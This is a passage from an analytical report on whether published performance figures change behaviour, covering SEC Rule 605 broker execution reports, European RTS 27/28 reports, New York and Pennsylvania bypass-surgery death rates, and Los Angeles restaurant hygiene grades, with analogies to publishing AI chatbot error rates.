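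Critics objected that the reports would overwhelm investors with data. The SEC conceded that most individuals wouldn't read them, and expected analysts, consultants, brokers and the financial press to produce summaries. It decided against giving each venue a single score because that would hide large differences, such as one venue being good with small orders and another with large ones. Rule 605 therefore avoids much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism, but it works only if the professionals have a reason to act on what they read.

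### Whether orders moved to cheaper venues

Boehmer, Jennings and Wei (2006), in *Public Disclosure and Private Decisions*, tested whether brokers sent fewer orders to expensive venues once the reports existed. They needed a measure of cost that was available before and after the rule, so they calculated spreads from public records of trades in NYSE-listed stocks. They compared the year to May 2001 with the year from December 2001.

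In the larger sample, of 1,016 stocks, a venue whose spread rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) lost 3.9 percent of its market share before the rule and 18.2 percent after it. A venue with 10 percent of the orders would have fallen to about 9.6 percent before the rule and 8.2 percent after it. The result is less certain in a smaller sample of 258 widely traded stocks. In one version of the analysis, brokers showed no significant response before the rule, and the venue lost 8 percent of its share after it. In another, brokers responded to a stock's spread in both periods, with no significant change between the two.

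A second test used the published reports themselves, from June 2001 to June 2004. When a venue reported a spread 5.4 cents wider, its share of orders for immediate trading at the best available price was about 4 percent lower two months later. This estimate allows for the trade records brokers could already buy, so brokers seem to have learned something new from the reports. Speed had a weaker and less consistent effect.

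Rule 605 covered only about a third of all orders, so Boehmer and colleagues also checked whether brokers were avoiding scrutiny by switching to order types that the reports left out. Instead, the covered share of trading grew at every venue. More brokers also began using several venues. Nearly three-fifths of the 164 brokers in one comparison used a single venue in 2001, but only about a third did in 2005.

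Another possible explanation is that brokers were adopting software in these years that searches several venues for the best current price. If the same venues stay cheap from month to month, such programs will send orders to the venues with good published figures even if nobody reads the reports. Adding each month's current spreads to the analysis shrank the effect of the older published ones by about a fifth, but didn't remove it. Boehmer and colleagues still warn that causation is difficult to infer from their before-and-after comparison.

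Expensive venues kept much of their business, and one likely reason is the mix of orders they received. Some orders come from traders who know something the venue doesn't, so the price tends to move against the venue soon after the trade. Suppose the midpoint in the earlier example rises from $20.04 to $20.05 within five minutes. The spread on the customer's $20.06 purchase, measured against the later midpoint, is then only 2 cents. This is the realized spread in Rule 605 reports. The NYSE had some of the widest effective spreads on simple orders but some of the narrowest realized spreads, which suggests that it received more of these harder orders. A broker who looked only at the effective spread could have mistaken harder orders for poor execution and left a good venue.

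### Whether trading became cheaper

Orders could move without anyone's prices improving, so the effect on costs matters more to investors. Zhao and Chung (2007), in *Information Disclosure and Market Quality*, found that effective and quoted spreads on NYSE, American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq stocks fell significantly after the rule took effect. They concluded that the SEC had achieved its aim.

However, trading was also becoming more automated, and by April 2001 American markets had switched from pricing stocks in sixteenths of a dollar to pricing them in cents. The switch cut the smallest possible gap between quotes from 6.25 cents to 1 cent. Bessembinder, a finance professor, found that quoted spreads fell substantially afterward, especially for heavily traded stocks. The NYSE switched in January 2001, in the middle of Boehmer and colleagues' "before" year, so their comparison may partly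 reflect the change in pricing.

Zhao and Chung argue that neither decimal pricing nor the long-term trend explains the fall they found. But Rule 605 applied to every venue, so they had no exempt American venues to use as a comparison group in a difference-in-differences study, and their conclusion depends on how well they adjusted for everything else. They also found that the number of shares on offer at the best price fell on the NYSE, which could make large trades harder, though they judged the market better overall.

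Boehmer and colleagues found that differences in effective spreads across venues roughly halved from August 2001 to June 2004, and the most expensive venues improved most. This pattern is harder to attribute to decimal pricing, because the switch was already complete. Competition over the published figures would produce it, but new technology could too. The reports probably lowered costs somewhat, but nobody knows by how much.

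### Brokers who barely adjust

Most American brokers stopped charging commissions in late 2019, and they now send most small investors' orders to a few large trading firms called wholesalers, such as Citadel and Virtu. For *Who Is Minding the Store?* (2024), Huang, Jorion and colleagues tested this system with their own money. Between December 2021 and May 2023, they made more than 150,000 trades, mostly of about $100 each, through accounts at six brokers. They placed identical orders at the same moment, so neither the stock nor the timing could explain differences in price.

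At each broker, some wholesalers consistently gave worse prices than others. The gap between the most and least expensive wholesaler ranged from 42 to 151 percent of the broker's average cost. Because the gaps lasted for months, a broker could have predicted which wholesaler would be cheap. Yet four of the six brokers (E*Trade, Fidelity, Schwab and TD Ameritrade) hardly changed each wholesaler's share of their orders in response to past prices. Among the four largest wholesalers, these brokers tended to send more orders to the expensive ones.

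Huang and colleagues calculated that costs would have fallen by 34 percent on average if each broker had sent all its orders to whichever wholesaler was cheapest the month before. That overstates the achievable savings, because no broker would send every order to one firm, and the wholesalers would change their prices if it did.

The other two brokers, Robinhood and Interactive Brokers, chose a wholesaler stock by stock and gave more weight to past prices. Even so, their customers paid more on average, apparently because wholesalers expect to lose more on those brokers' orders. When the wholesaler Jane Street began taking Robinhood's orders in early 2022, the other wholesalers handling them cut customers' costs by 14 percent on average, so they could evidently have afforded to offer better prices earlier.

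*What Does Best Execution Look Like?* (Ernst, Malenko and colleagues, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about brokers. It used internal records from three anonymous brokers that together handle more than half of the retail market. All three sent more orders to wholesalers that gave better prices. When a wholesaler's effective spread rose by one percentage point of the quoted spread, it received 1.0 to 1.2 percent fewer orders.

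The studies may both be right, because they mostly looked at different orders. Nearly all of Huang and colleagues' trades were for fewer than 100 shares, and a broker might choose its wholesalers by how they handle larger orders. Brokers that volunteer their records may also be unusually attentive. One of the three brokers that Ernst and colleagues studied did little about small orders at first. After it made them a priority, wholesalers cut the effective spread on those orders from over 80 percent of the quoted spread to under 30 percent, but prices on large orders got worse. The wholesalers had moved some of their effort to what the broker was now measuring. Dranove and Jin describe the same danger with mandatory figures.

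Rule 605 reports left out orders for fewer than 100 shares throughout this period, so brokers had no published figures on the cost of these small trades. Their weak response to those costs is perhaps more worrying than a failure to use published figures, because each broker had its own records of how every wholesaler had treated its customers. Those records were more detailed than anything a regulator would publish, but most of the brokers in Huang and colleagues' study still didn't act on them for these trades.

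### The broker chooses and the customer pays

The simplest explanation is that the customer, rather than the broker, loses the $10 in the earlier example, and few customers will notice. Payments from wholesalers to brokers are another obvious possibility, but Huang and colleagues doubt that they explain how brokers choose between wholesalers, because a broker typically sets the same rate for all of them.

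The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires brokers to seek the most favorable price they reasonably can for customers. Brokers must review the quality of their trades at least every quarter, and if another venue does materially better, they must change where they send orders or justify not doing so. FINRA sometimes enforces this duty. Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance* reports an $850,000 settlement over claims that the online broker Tastytrade failed to review its trades properly. But brokers have some discretion, since they may also consider speed, reliability and the risk of depending on one firm.

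Huang and colleagues use a simple model to show what happens when brokers are slow to move. A broker divides its orders between two wholesalers and finds it costly to change the split, perhaps because this takes staff time or new software. Knowing this, the wholesalers charge:

wholesaler A's price = f + s(1 + σ)/3

wholesaler B's price = f + s(2 − σ)/3

Here f is a wholesaler's cost of handling an order, s measures the broker's cost of moving orders, and σ is A's initial share. If f is 2 cents, s is 3 cents and σ is 70 percent, A charges 3.7 cents and B charges 3.3. The broker moves some orders to B, but A keeps about 57 percent of all orders at the higher price. If moving orders cost the broker twice as much, both wholesalers' markups would double.

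In this model the broker knows both prices exactly, so better information wouldn't help. A also charges more than B because it already has most of the orders, which matches what Huang and colleagues found at the four slow brokers.

### The 2024 amendments

In 2024 the SEC made its first substantive update to Rule 605 since 2000. The SEC's *Disclosure of Order Execution Information* (2024) extends the monthly reports to larger brokers, so customers will be able to compare brokers directly instead of judging a broker by the venues it uses. PolicyRisk's *SEC Grants Exemptions for Enhanced Stock Execution Reports* gives the threshold as 100,000 customer accounts. The reports now also cover orders for fewer than 100 shares, and every reporting company must add a short summary to the detailed data.

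The SEC cites both early studies in support of the original rule but acknowledges that the rule's effects are hard to isolate because the market has changed so much.

Companies originally had to comply by December 14, 2025, but the SEC's *Extension of Compliance Date for Disclosure of Order Execution Information* (2025) moved the date to August 1, 2026. The SEC issued its *Order Granting Limited Exemptions Pursuant to Rule 605(b) of Regulation NMS* (2026) in April. With the August compliance date, the first new reports, covering August trades, were due by the end of September. A few months of figures can't show whether customers will leave expensive brokers or whether those brokers will improve.

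The new reports may still not show how well each wholesaler executes orders from each broker's customers. Ernst and colleagues say the amended rule provides this breakdown, Huang and colleagues say it doesn't, and the SEC's summary of the changes doesn't mention one. Without this breakdown, differences between brokers' customers will continue to distort comparisons between wholesalers. Huang and colleagues found that cheaper wholesalers attract more orders from brokers with riskier customers, which makes those wholesalers' overall averages look worse than they should.

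### Why Europe gave up its reports

The European Union introduced similar reports in 2018, and Britain kept them when it left. Under a standard called RTS 27, trading venues published quarterly data on price, cost, speed and the likelihood of completing a trade. Under RTS 28, brokers and other investment firms published an annual list of the five venues they used most for each type of investment, with a summary of the quality of execution they had obtained.

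Hardly anyone read the reports. When the EU suspended the RTS 27 reports in 2021, lawmakers cited the very low number of visits to their web pages and said the reports didn't allow meaningful comparisons. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority abolished both kinds of report that December, after the industry told it that they were expensive to produce and of little use to investors. The EU decided in 2024 to abolish both.

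Low page views alone wouldn't prove that the reports were useless, because one data company could download a file once and sell its analysis to a hundred brokers, as the SEC had expected American companies to do. But in Europe the professionals said they had little use for the reports. European firms also had a duty to seek the best result for their customers, so a lack of legal pressure wasn't the reason.

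Several differences in design probably mattered more. American venues measure every trade against an official, continuously updated national best price. Europe had no equivalent for shares, so it was difficult to tell whether a venue had given a good price or had traded at a quiet moment. RTS 27 also covered bonds and derivatives, including many that rarely trade, while Rule 605 covers only stocks. American venues have one month to publish. European venues had three months after the end of each quarter, so some of their data was almost six months old when it appeared.

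The American reports also contain a huge amount of data and are hardly easier to read than the European ones, so a person looking for a broker would get little from either. But analysts could turn the American data into a meaningful ranking, which they mostly couldn't do with the European data. For AI statistics, a common definition of an error is therefore more important than an attractive web page.

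### Which AI customers could use such figures

A bank that buys an AI system to help its own analysts is in a good position to use published error rates. Its purchasing staff can interpret them, and the bank itself loses money when the system is wrong. It could also compare the published figures with its own records, as a large broker can check a venue's report against its own trades.

The electricity supplier from earlier sections is more like a broker. It chooses the language model behind its chatbot, but a customer who loses power after bad advice suffers most of the harm. The supplier would also have to test and adjust its chatbot again if it changed models, so the model's developer could fall behind its rivals for some time without losing the account. The supplier would therefore understand the figures but have little reason to act on them. A legislature could give it a reason by making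 it compensate customers for harmful errors. The legislature could also copy FINRA and require the supplier to review the figures every quarter and either switch models or explain why not, though brokers' behavior suggests that such a duty isn't always enough.

People who choose a chatbot for themselves, by contrast, suffer from its wrong answers and can change apps in minutes, but few will study a table of error rates, just as few patients switch hospitals over published death rates. They would depend on journalists and reviewers to turn the figures into advice. A reviewer who says that one chatbot gets medical questions wrong twice as often as another could influence many people who never see the reports.

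## Hospital death rates and the avoidance of hard cases

Few patients check surgeons' death rates before heart surgery, but surgeons and hospital managers read them. They can lower the rates by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s, fewer patients died after the operation. Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline came from better surgery.

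### What the two states published

Bypass surgery uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. New York's reporting program began in 1989, after hospital data revealed large differences in surgical results, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). On December 5, 1990, The New York Times printed the number of operations and the adjusted death rate for every hospital in the state that performed bypass surgery.

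The state had not planned to name surgeons, but the Long Island newspaper Newsday sued for their figures, won, and published them in December 1991 (Zhang 2011, *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*). From 1992 the state published figures for both hospitals and surgeons every year, using one year of results for hospitals and three for surgeons. Each entry gave the actual, expected and adjusted death rates with a confidence interval, and the reports marked rates that differed significantly from the state average.

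New York adjusted for risk with the observed-over-expected method already described for chatbots. It predicted each patient's risk from clinical records covering roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes, kidney failure and earlier heart attacks. Even so, the first death rates for surgeons ranged from 0 to 62 percent, with a median of 3.5 percent, as Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2004) note in *Quality report cards, selection of cardiac surgeons, and racial disparities*. The 62 percent rate probably reflects very few operations. The state's reports listed only surgeons who had done at least 200 operations in three years.

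The main readers were cardiologists, the heart doctors who refer patients to surgeons, and the state sent each of them a copy. Hospitals and surgeons with very high death rates also faced a review by the state's cardiac advisory committee, which could ask them to stop operating temporarily. Two hospitals suspended bypass surgery, one for four months and the other for a year. New York combined publication with supervision, so its results can't show what publication alone would have done.

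Pennsylvania began publishing adjusted death rates for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. By 2015, California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also published rates for surgeons, according to *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*.

### Fewer deaths among the patients who had surgery

The early results looked excellent. Hannan and colleagues (1994) found that New York's adjusted death rate fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992, a drop of 41 percent. Peterson and colleagues (1998) compared elderly patients in New York with those elsewhere and estimated that the reports had cut deaths within 30 days of surgery by 0.7 percentage points.

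Bypass surgery was also becoming safer in places without reports. Ghali and colleagues (1997) found that deaths fell between 1990 and 1992 in Massachusetts, which published no reports at the time, and that the drop was not significantly different from New York's.

Both favorable studies also counted only people who had the operation. Suppose 900 fairly healthy patients and 100 very ill ones come to a hospital for bypass surgery. The operation kills 1 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, but 40 percent of the very ill would die without it. If the hospital operates on everyone, 29 patients die, a death rate of 2.9 percent. If it turns away the very ill, 9 of its 900 surgical patients die, and its death rate falls to 1 percent. But 40 of the people it refused also die, so total deaths rise from 29 to 49.

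If the state's records showed what made those 100 patients so ill, adjustment would lower the hospital's expected deaths from 29 to 9 along with its actual deaths, and the hospital would gain nothing by turning them away. If the records didn't show how ill they were, the state would expect 26 deaths among the other 900 patients, and the hospital would look superb with only 9.

In a survey by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 63 percent of heart surgeons in Pennsylvania said public reports on death rates had made them less willing to operate on the sickest patients, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. Omoigui and colleagues (1996) found that a larger share of high-risk patients left New York for surgery after the reports began there. The surgeons surveyed may have exaggerated, since many disliked the reports, and neither study shows what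 happened to the patients.

### Why refusing patients can pay even after adjustment

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why a surgeon might turn away sick patients even though the state adjusts death rates for illness. The simplest is that the surgeon knows things about patients that the state's data leave out. Two patients may both have "diabetes" on their records, but the surgeon can see that one is much frailer. Refusing that patient removes a likely death from the surgeon's record and hardly changes the expected death rate.

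Avoiding sicker patients can also hide a surgeon's weakness. Suppose the statewide death rate is 1 percent for healthier patients and 8 percent for sicker ones, while one surgeon's rates are 1 percent and 12 percent. If she operates on 100 of each, 13 die when the state expected 9, so her record looks poor. If she operates on 200 healthier patients instead, 2 die, as the state expected. Even perfectly accurate risk adjustment can't detect a weakness that appears only in operations she no longer performs.

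The last reason surgeons avoid hard cases is fear of bad luck. A patient with a 20 percent risk of dying adds 0.2 to a surgeon's expected deaths. The surgeon's record improves by 0.2 of a death if the patient lives and worsens by 0.8 if the patient dies. These results cancel out over a large number of patients, but a surgeon who does 70 operations a year may not see enough patients for that to happen. Refusing is safer if landing at the bottom of a public table could ruin a career and moving up a few places brings little benefit.

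### Following everyone who had a heart attack

Dranove and colleagues studied people over 65 admitted to a hospital with a heart attack, because surgeons couldn't choose who was in this group. A heart attack is an emergency, and most patients stay wherever the ambulance takes them. Many are candidates for bypass surgery, and in 1994, 16 percent of them had it within a year. If surgeons refused the sickest, those patients would drop out of the surgical figures but remain in this group.

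The data covered nearly all such patients in Medicare from 1987 to 1994, about 1.77 million people, along with 968,000 Medicare patients who had bypass surgery for any reason. The study used difference-in-differences to compare New York from 1991 and Pennsylvania from 1993 with all other states. It measured how ill patients already were by their hospital costs in the year before admission.

Surgical patients in the two states became healthier. Between 1990 and 1994 their average hospital costs in the year before surgery fell by 7 percent, while the average in the other states stayed flat. In the full analysis, the reports reduced illness severity among surgical patients by about 4 to 5 percent. Heart-attack patients showed no such decline, so the population as a whole had not become healthier.

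As supporters had hoped, the reports also changed where heart-attack patients were treated. Patients within each hospital became more alike, and teaching hospitals, which are probably better on average, treated more of the sickest. But patients became less likely to get surgery or angioplasty (opening the artery with a small balloon) within a day of arriving.

The table gives the estimated effects in the year after a heart attack. "Sicker" patients are those who had also been in a hospital during the previous year.

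| | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | +0.81 points | +0.16 points |
| Had angioplasty | −1.73 points | −1.50 points |
| Returned with heart failure | −0.20 points | +2.07 points |
| Returned with another heart attack | −0.15 points | +0.40 points |
| Hospital spending | +3% | +6% |

The extra bypass operations went to healthier patients, who gained little from them. Sicker patients got fewer angioplasties and came back more often with heart failure or another heart attack, which helps explain why their care cost more. The evidence on deaths is weaker. In one version of the analysis, the one-year death rate among sicker patients rose by 0.82 percentage points, but in the version in the table it did not change significantly. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

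They then repeated the analysis on surgical patients alone, as earlier researchers had done, and found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, close to Peterson's estimate for deaths within 30 days. The reports therefore appear to succeed when the analysis covers only people who had the operation, but to fail when it covers everyone who might have needed it.

### How far to trust the result

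Several checks supported the main findings. When Dranove and colleagues compared New York and Pennsylvania only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, bypass surgery still shifted toward healthier patients and sicker patients still did worse, though the increase in spending was no longer statistically significant. The shift and the harm to sicker patients also remained when they allowed for a separate long-term trend in the two states. The number of heart attacks didn't change in a way that could explain the results.

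The size of the harm is harder to accept. For every 100 sicker patients, about 1.5 fewer had angioplasty and the number having bypass surgery hardly changed, yet about 2 more were readmitted with heart failure. The missing procedures can't account for all of that, even if each one would have prevented a readmission. Dranove and colleagues call the effect large but plausible, and suggest that delays and other unobserved changes in care explain the rest. They may be right, but something else could also have gone wrong in the two states at about the same time, which is difficult to rule out with only two states publishing.

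They also warn that they measured only short-run effects. Their data end four years after New York's first report and two years after Pennsylvania's, which leaves little time for weak surgeons to quit or for hospitals to train better ones.

They also don't think all such reports are harmful, and they suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness instead of only those who had a particular operation. A hospital would then gain nothing by refusing to operate, because the refused patient would still count. For a chatbot, this would mean tracking the results for everyone who asked for help, including those it refused.

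### Whether patients went to better surgeons

Publication could also have saved lives by moving patients to better surgeons. Mukamel and colleagues studied how surgeons were chosen for 13,078 Medicare patients in New York in 1991 and 1992, just before and after the surgeons' death rates were published. They divided each surgeon's rate into a part people could have guessed from, say, the surgeon's hospital and years of experience, and a hidden part that only the report revealed. In 1991 the hidden part had almost no effect on which surgeons were chosen. In 1992 each extra percentage point in the hidden part lowered a surgeon's odds of being chosen by about 6 percent. Black patients responded to the published rates as strongly as white patients did.

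Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, studied New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999. A hospital the state flagged for high mortality lost about five bypass patients a month over the next year, or 10 percent of an average hospital's total. Nearly all of those patients were low-risk. Hospitals flagged for low mortality did not measurably gain patients.

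That seems to conflict with Dranove's result, since a hospital worried about its figures should have turned away its riskiest patients first. But Cutler and colleagues compared New York hospitals with one another, starting after the first report. If surgeons throughout the state had become equally cautious, the comparison would not have shown it.

The marked hospitals' adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 3.8 percent before the mark. Some of this drop may have been chance. A hospital is more likely to be marked after an unusually bad year, and it will probably do better later even if nobody changes anything. The marks relied on results two or three years old, so much of that improvement should have come before publication, but the average from before the mark still includes the bad year.

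Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The Predictive Accuracy of the New York State Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery Report-Card System*, found that patients who went to a hospital or surgeon in the top quarter of the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who went to one in the bottom quarter. Yet good or bad results had no detectable effect on market share afterward. The studies are compatible if patients and cardiologists reacted to the first surprising figures and to official warnings, but took little notice of ordinary differences in the tables.

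### Surgeons who left and surgeons who improved

Jha and Epstein found that surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. Their departure can save lives even if no patient reads the figures, but some of those who leave may be competent surgeons who had a run of bad luck or took the hardest cases.

Zhang describes how one New York hospital used its results. An internal review found that its best surgeon was fully booked with routine operations, so two surgeons with little training in adult heart surgery were handling most of the urgent cases. The hospital hired someone to take over some of the routine work, gave its best surgeon more of the difficult cases, and asked the other two to stop doing bypass surgery.

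Changes like this don't seem to have been typical. Zhang found no overall tendency for New York hospitals to match their riskiest patients with their best surgeons after the reports began. Hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn, which faced more competition, did match them this way after the state published hospital death rates, but the effect weakened once surgeons' own rates were public. A hospital wants its best surgeon to take the hardest cases, but a surgeon whose own death rate is published may prefer to avoid them.

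Surgeons may also improve because they dislike learning that their colleagues do better. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, tried to separate this motive from money among surgeons in Pennsylvania. Surgeons already knew how many of their own patients had died, but not how their results compared with other surgeons' after risk adjustment. Kolstad estimated how much business each surgeon stood to gain or lose from the reports, and separately how much the comparison with peers would have surprised them. Surgeons responded four times as strongly to the news about their peers as to the financial incentive.

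This is encouraging for supporters of disclosure, because it means that publication can work even when customers ignore it. But the state might have achieved the same effect by sending each surgeon the comparison privately.

### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared improvement efforts at hospitals that received a public report, a private report or no report. In 2001 an employers' group in Madison, Wisconsin, published a report on deaths and complications at 24 hospitals. It was easy to read, with the best hospitals at the top, and it reached the public through a newspaper insert, employers' mailings and libraries. The researchers randomly assigned the state's other general hospitals to receive a private report on their own results or no report. About nine months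 later, they asked all the hospitals which improvement activities they were carrying out.

| Average number of activities | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetrics (out of 7) | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Heart care (out of 4) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

In heart care, the private report made almost no difference. Managers at the publicly listed hospitals thought the report would affect their hospital's image but not its market share, so they seem to have cared more about reputation than about losing patients. They were the most critical of the report's accuracy, especially if their own hospital had done badly.

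The comparison between public and private reports is weaker than it looks because the researchers didn't choose the 24 public hospitals at random. They all served one region, where large employers were already taking an interest in quality. Nobody had counted improvement activities before the report, so the public group may already have been doing more. The hospitals also described their own efforts, and those that had just appeared in the newspaper had a reason to overstate them.

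*Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005), a follow-up study, found that care had improved in the clinical area covered by the report. Consumer surveys also suggested that the hospitals' reputations had changed. These findings make it less likely that the reported efforts were only claims, though the follow-up compared the same groups as the earlier study.

### The randomized trial in Ontario

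In *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*, Tu, Donovan and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 86 hospital organizations in Ontario, Canada, to two groups. They published the first group's results in January 2004 and the second's in September 2005. The report covered 12 measures of heart-attack care and 6 of heart-failure care, such as whether suitable patients got a recommended drug, but not death rates. The researchers' own nurses collected the data from patient records, so hospitals had little chance to manipulate it.

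The first release led to 103 television, radio and newspaper stories. But when the researchers checked care from April 2004 to March 2005, hospitals in the early group had improved their overall heart-attack score by only 1.5 percentage points more than the others. The confidence interval ran from 2.2 points worse to 5.1 points better. For heart failure the difference was 0.6 points. Only 2 of the 18 separate measures improved significantly more in the early group, and chance alone would produce about one.

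Unexpectedly, the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days was 2.5 percentage points lower in the early group, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.9 points. Hospitals may have improved in ways that the 12 measures missed. But deaths were one of many secondary outcomes, the result was barely significant, and the treatments that should have prevented those deaths had hardly changed. Relying on this result without a second trial would be unwise.

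The trial may also understate what regular publication can do. The American College of Cardiology's *Enhanced Feedback for Effective Cardiac Treatment* (2010) suggests that the news coverage may have also prompted hospitals in the delayed group to improve, which would shrink the difference between the groups. According to MDedge's *Hospital Report Cards Don't Improve Cardiac Care*, Tu and his colleagues pointed out that they had published only one report and that frequent reports might have worked better. The figures were also three to five years old when they appeared, so managers could plausibly have dismissed them as out of date.

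### Why the studies disagree

Observational studies found most of the large improvements, probably in part because heart care was improving everywhere. In a comparison over time, progress that would have happened anyway looks like an effect of the reports. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a review that pools earlier studies, includes the example of Cleveland, where death rates fell during a public reporting program in the 1990s, but no faster than in the rest of Ohio.

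Voluntary programs are also hard to evaluate because hospitals choose whether to publish. In January 2026, *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes in the Get With The Guidelines–Stroke Registry* found that 95.2 percent of patients at hospitals with public reporting received every recommended element of stroke care, compared with 92.3 percent at other hospitals. If good hospitals are more willing to publish, as the theory of unraveling predicts, some of that gap existed before public reporting began.

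Another, simpler explanation for the difference between New York and Ontario is that they published different figures. A New York surgeon who refused a dangerous operation kept that patient out of the death rate. An Ontario hospital that failed to treat a suitable patient got a lower score, because the denominator included every patient who should have had the treatment. Ontario's hospitals therefore had much less to gain from selecting patients. They also faced less pressure, since the report named no surgeons, gave no death rates and carried no threat of suspension. The trial is good evidence about a single report on routine care, but it provides little evidence about annual death rates backed by a regulator.

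Better scores on recommended treatment don't guarantee better results for patients, either. *Public Reporting on the Quality of Care in Patients with Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that public reports in South Korea led more hospitals to restore blood flow to the heart as recommended, but deaths from heart attacks did not fall significantly. In Ontario, deaths fell even though scores on recommended treatment did not improve significantly.

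The broadest careful summary is still Cochrane's 2018 review of published performance figures in health care, which covers 12 studies, including four randomized trials. It found low-certainty evidence that publication may make little or no difference to patients' choices or providers' performance, but may slightly improve some patient outcomes. A more recent but less systematic review by Leivaditis and colleagues also found modest improvements, along with signs that surgeons avoid high-risk cases.

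The Cochrane reviewers found no evidence on adverse effects in their 12 studies. This doesn't rule out that doctors avoided hard cases, because a study can detect that only by following the patients they turned away.

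## Restaurant hygiene grades and a celebrated result that did not hold

Surgeons could improve their published death rates by refusing dangerous cases, but restaurants have no similar way to improve their hygiene grades, because government inspectors arrive unannounced and assess the restaurants themselves. For years, the grades in Los Angeles were the standard example of disclosure that worked. Two economists reported in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20 percent, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider cited the grades as a success. In 2019, other researchers showed that the fall in admissions probably had a different cause.

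### How a kitchen gets its letter

In Los Angeles County, a restaurant inspector starts from 100 and deducts a fixed number of points for each violation. Food at an unsafe temperature loses 5 points, signs of cockroaches 3, and a dirty toilet 2. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. The grade goes on a card in the restaurant's window until the next inspection. If the score is below 70, the card shows the number instead of a letter. Inspectors come about twice a year.

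A restaurant with all three of those violations would score exactly 90 and get an A. If the inspector also noticed badly washed cutlery, the restaurant would lose another 5 points and get a B.

The restaurant can't choose what to count or how to count it, whereas an insurer or a robotaxi company partly can. But the inspector has to tell the manager the result in person, and both know how much one violation can matter.

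### What Jin and Leslie found

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted for grade cards, which inspectors began issuing in January 1998. Each city in the county then decided whether to make restaurants display them. Until a city required display, its restaurants still received cards but did not have to post them.

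In 2003 Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported three effects, the first on inspection scores. The average score rose from about 75 to about 90 between 1996 and 1998, but the county had also changed its scoring rules twice. After allowing for those changes, they estimated that compulsory grade cards raised scores by 4.4 points and voluntary ones by 3.3.

Customers also responded. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene score did. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. For an average restaurant, the increase that came with an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

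Higher scores could mean that kitchens were cleaner or that inspectors were more lenient. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors don't record. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, rose slightly in Los Angeles, so people there were not simply going to the hospital less. In a regression on data from 1995 to 1999, they estimated that the cards reduced food-related admissions by about 20 percent. They also estimated that customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, and concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

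### An outbreak before the grades

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) grew out of plans for a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. The researchers had meant to measure hospital admissions, but these varied so much from year to year that even a 20 percent fall would have been hard to detect. They wanted to know why the fall had been so clear in Los Angeles.

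They first reproduced the original result using the same five years. Then they extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added the illnesses that California's doctors and laboratories must report by law, which are far more numerous than admissions. In the longer data, they found one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. It peaked in Southern California around 1994, while Northern California had no comparable rise. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch, and egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules.

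The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

When Los Angeles introduced restaurant grade cards in 1998, its salmonella rate fell by 20 percent. The rate fell by 41 percent in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, too late to show the outbreak building up, and they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which had escaped it. As a result, the end of an egg-related outbreak looked like an effect of the grade cards.

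### The placebo test

A placebo test applies a study's method to a place or time where the policy did not change, and a sound method should find no effect there. Ho and colleagues ran Jin and Leslie's regression as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grade cards in 1998, though none of them had. Orange County had no grades, and San Diego had been grading restaurants since 1947.

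The regression still estimated that compulsory cards had cut admissions in these counties by about 24 percent and voluntary cards by about 27 percent. In Los Angeles, which actually had the cards, the same calculation gave 27 percent for compulsory cards and 24 percent for voluntary ones.

### The missing term

The regression also had a technical fault. Jin and Leslie's reasoning amounts to difference-in-differences done twice, which economists call triple differences:

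effect = (change in foodborne illness in Los Angeles − change in foodborne illness elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change in other digestive illness elsewhere)

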